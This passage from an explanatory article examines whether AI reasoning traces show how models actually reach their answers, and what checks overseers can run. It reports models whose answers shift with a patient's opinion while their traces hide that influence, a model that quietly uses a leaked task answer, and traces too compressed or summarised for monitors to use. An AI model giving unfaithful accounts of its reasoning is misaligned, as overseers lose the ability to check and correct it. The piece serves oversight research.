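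Most of the difference came from shorter traces that left out the evidence the monitor needed, and some traces were nearly empty. On several tasks, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces. It remained on a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of it. The hint studies found the same pattern in much older models. However, Astra's final answers on these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an overseer should read the final answer as well as the trace.

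Anthropic's card has a comparable result for Mythos 5.1. When the answer to a coding task had leaked into its working environment, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, but significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

Overseers outside OpenAI may have less to read. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes its traces in a compressed style and uses phrases with unclear meaning more often than earlier models did. The summaries that OpenAI provides in place of the full trace were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated hacking tasks. If a summary leaves out the 0.02 and the 0.1, an overseer can't use them to check the calculation.

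### Grading each step

Some developers read the steps of a trace and also use them in training. A process reward model scores each step, usually for validity, and training makes high-scoring steps more probable. Korbak and colleagues discuss this as part of process supervision, which also includes rewarding traces for being short or following a certain style.

Such grading may reward text that has little effect on the answer. In the pen-shop problem, a model would earn credit for "14 × 6 = 84" whether or not it used the 84. If it reached 202 directly from the question, the training would only teach it to write correct sums beside its answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that optimising traces in this way might make them a less faithful record of the model's decisions. Grading steps by their effect on the final answer is also risky, since it could favour lines that merely restate the answer.

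Rewarding only the final answer made valid traces rarer in the maze-solving model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained. Grading the steps could at least keep the written calculations correct, so that someone can check them. Korbak and colleagues think this kind of process supervision might also help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

A developer can't keep reasoning traces informative just by avoiding training that grades them directly. OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading put no significant pressure on Astra's traces, yet they were less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

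### Checks an overseer can run

A program can recompute the figures with almost no compute by finding expressions such as "0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002" and evaluating them. It needs some tolerance for rounding, but a loose tolerance will accept fitted numbers such as Haiku's 0.8. The program will miss calculations that the model writes in words or in a compressed style. It also won't detect that an agent wrote 17 boxes instead of 14 unless it compares the inputs with the question.

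If the overseer mainly cares whether the answer is right, it is better to have a person or a second model solve the problem from the question alone. A solver who sees the first trace may adopt a false result from it, as some of the reasoning models that Cui and colleagues tested did. If the second answer is also 202, it hardly matters whether the first model used its 84. Using a second model of the same size roughly doubles the computation. Two similar models may also make the same mistake, and neither can confirm a probability like 0.02 without data on past failures.

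A few lines of code can compare the answer with the last number in the trace, which catches a model that calculates 202 and then reports 212. A match means little, because a model that copies the last number will match it even when the steps are wrong. The comparison will also raise false alarms when a trace ends with a check or a change of units. For the database agent, the overseer would compare the agent's action with the "proceed" or "stop" in its trace.

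An overseer who wants to know whether the model used its numbers has to run an experiment on the same model and kind of task, because dependence on a number varies with how easily the model can do without it. The experiment that takes the least compute is to make the model answer without a trace, as METR did with its clues, because the replies are shorter than ordinary answers. If the model nearly always fails, it must be getting something from its trace, but success shows only that it could do without one. Some of these tests need the developer's help, since OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off.

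Altering numbers in the trace is more demanding because the experimenter needs many continuations for each change and must be able to edit the model's own turn. Editing a number can also change how the model treats it. If the trace already states the answer, the experiment needs Garcia's controls.

An experimenter can change the question or the instructions, as with the database agent's limit, without editing the trace, but then has to know how often the agent would have made the same decision anyway. Suppose the agent proceeds in 90 of 100 runs with a limit of 0.01 and in 60 of 100 with a limit of 0.001. The limit clearly has some influence, but even the stricter one stops the agent in only 40 runs. The limit can therefore account for at most 40 of the 90 decisions to proceed, and the traces may not show which ones.

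A test with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. If the agent respects the limit in all of $n$ runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level, so an agent that passes 100 runs could still fail about once in 33. The overseer also has to repeat the tests when the model changes. Results from GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't carry over to Astra, and results at one reasoning setting may not carry over to another, since a setting that shortens the trace can remove the calculation the overseer meant to check.
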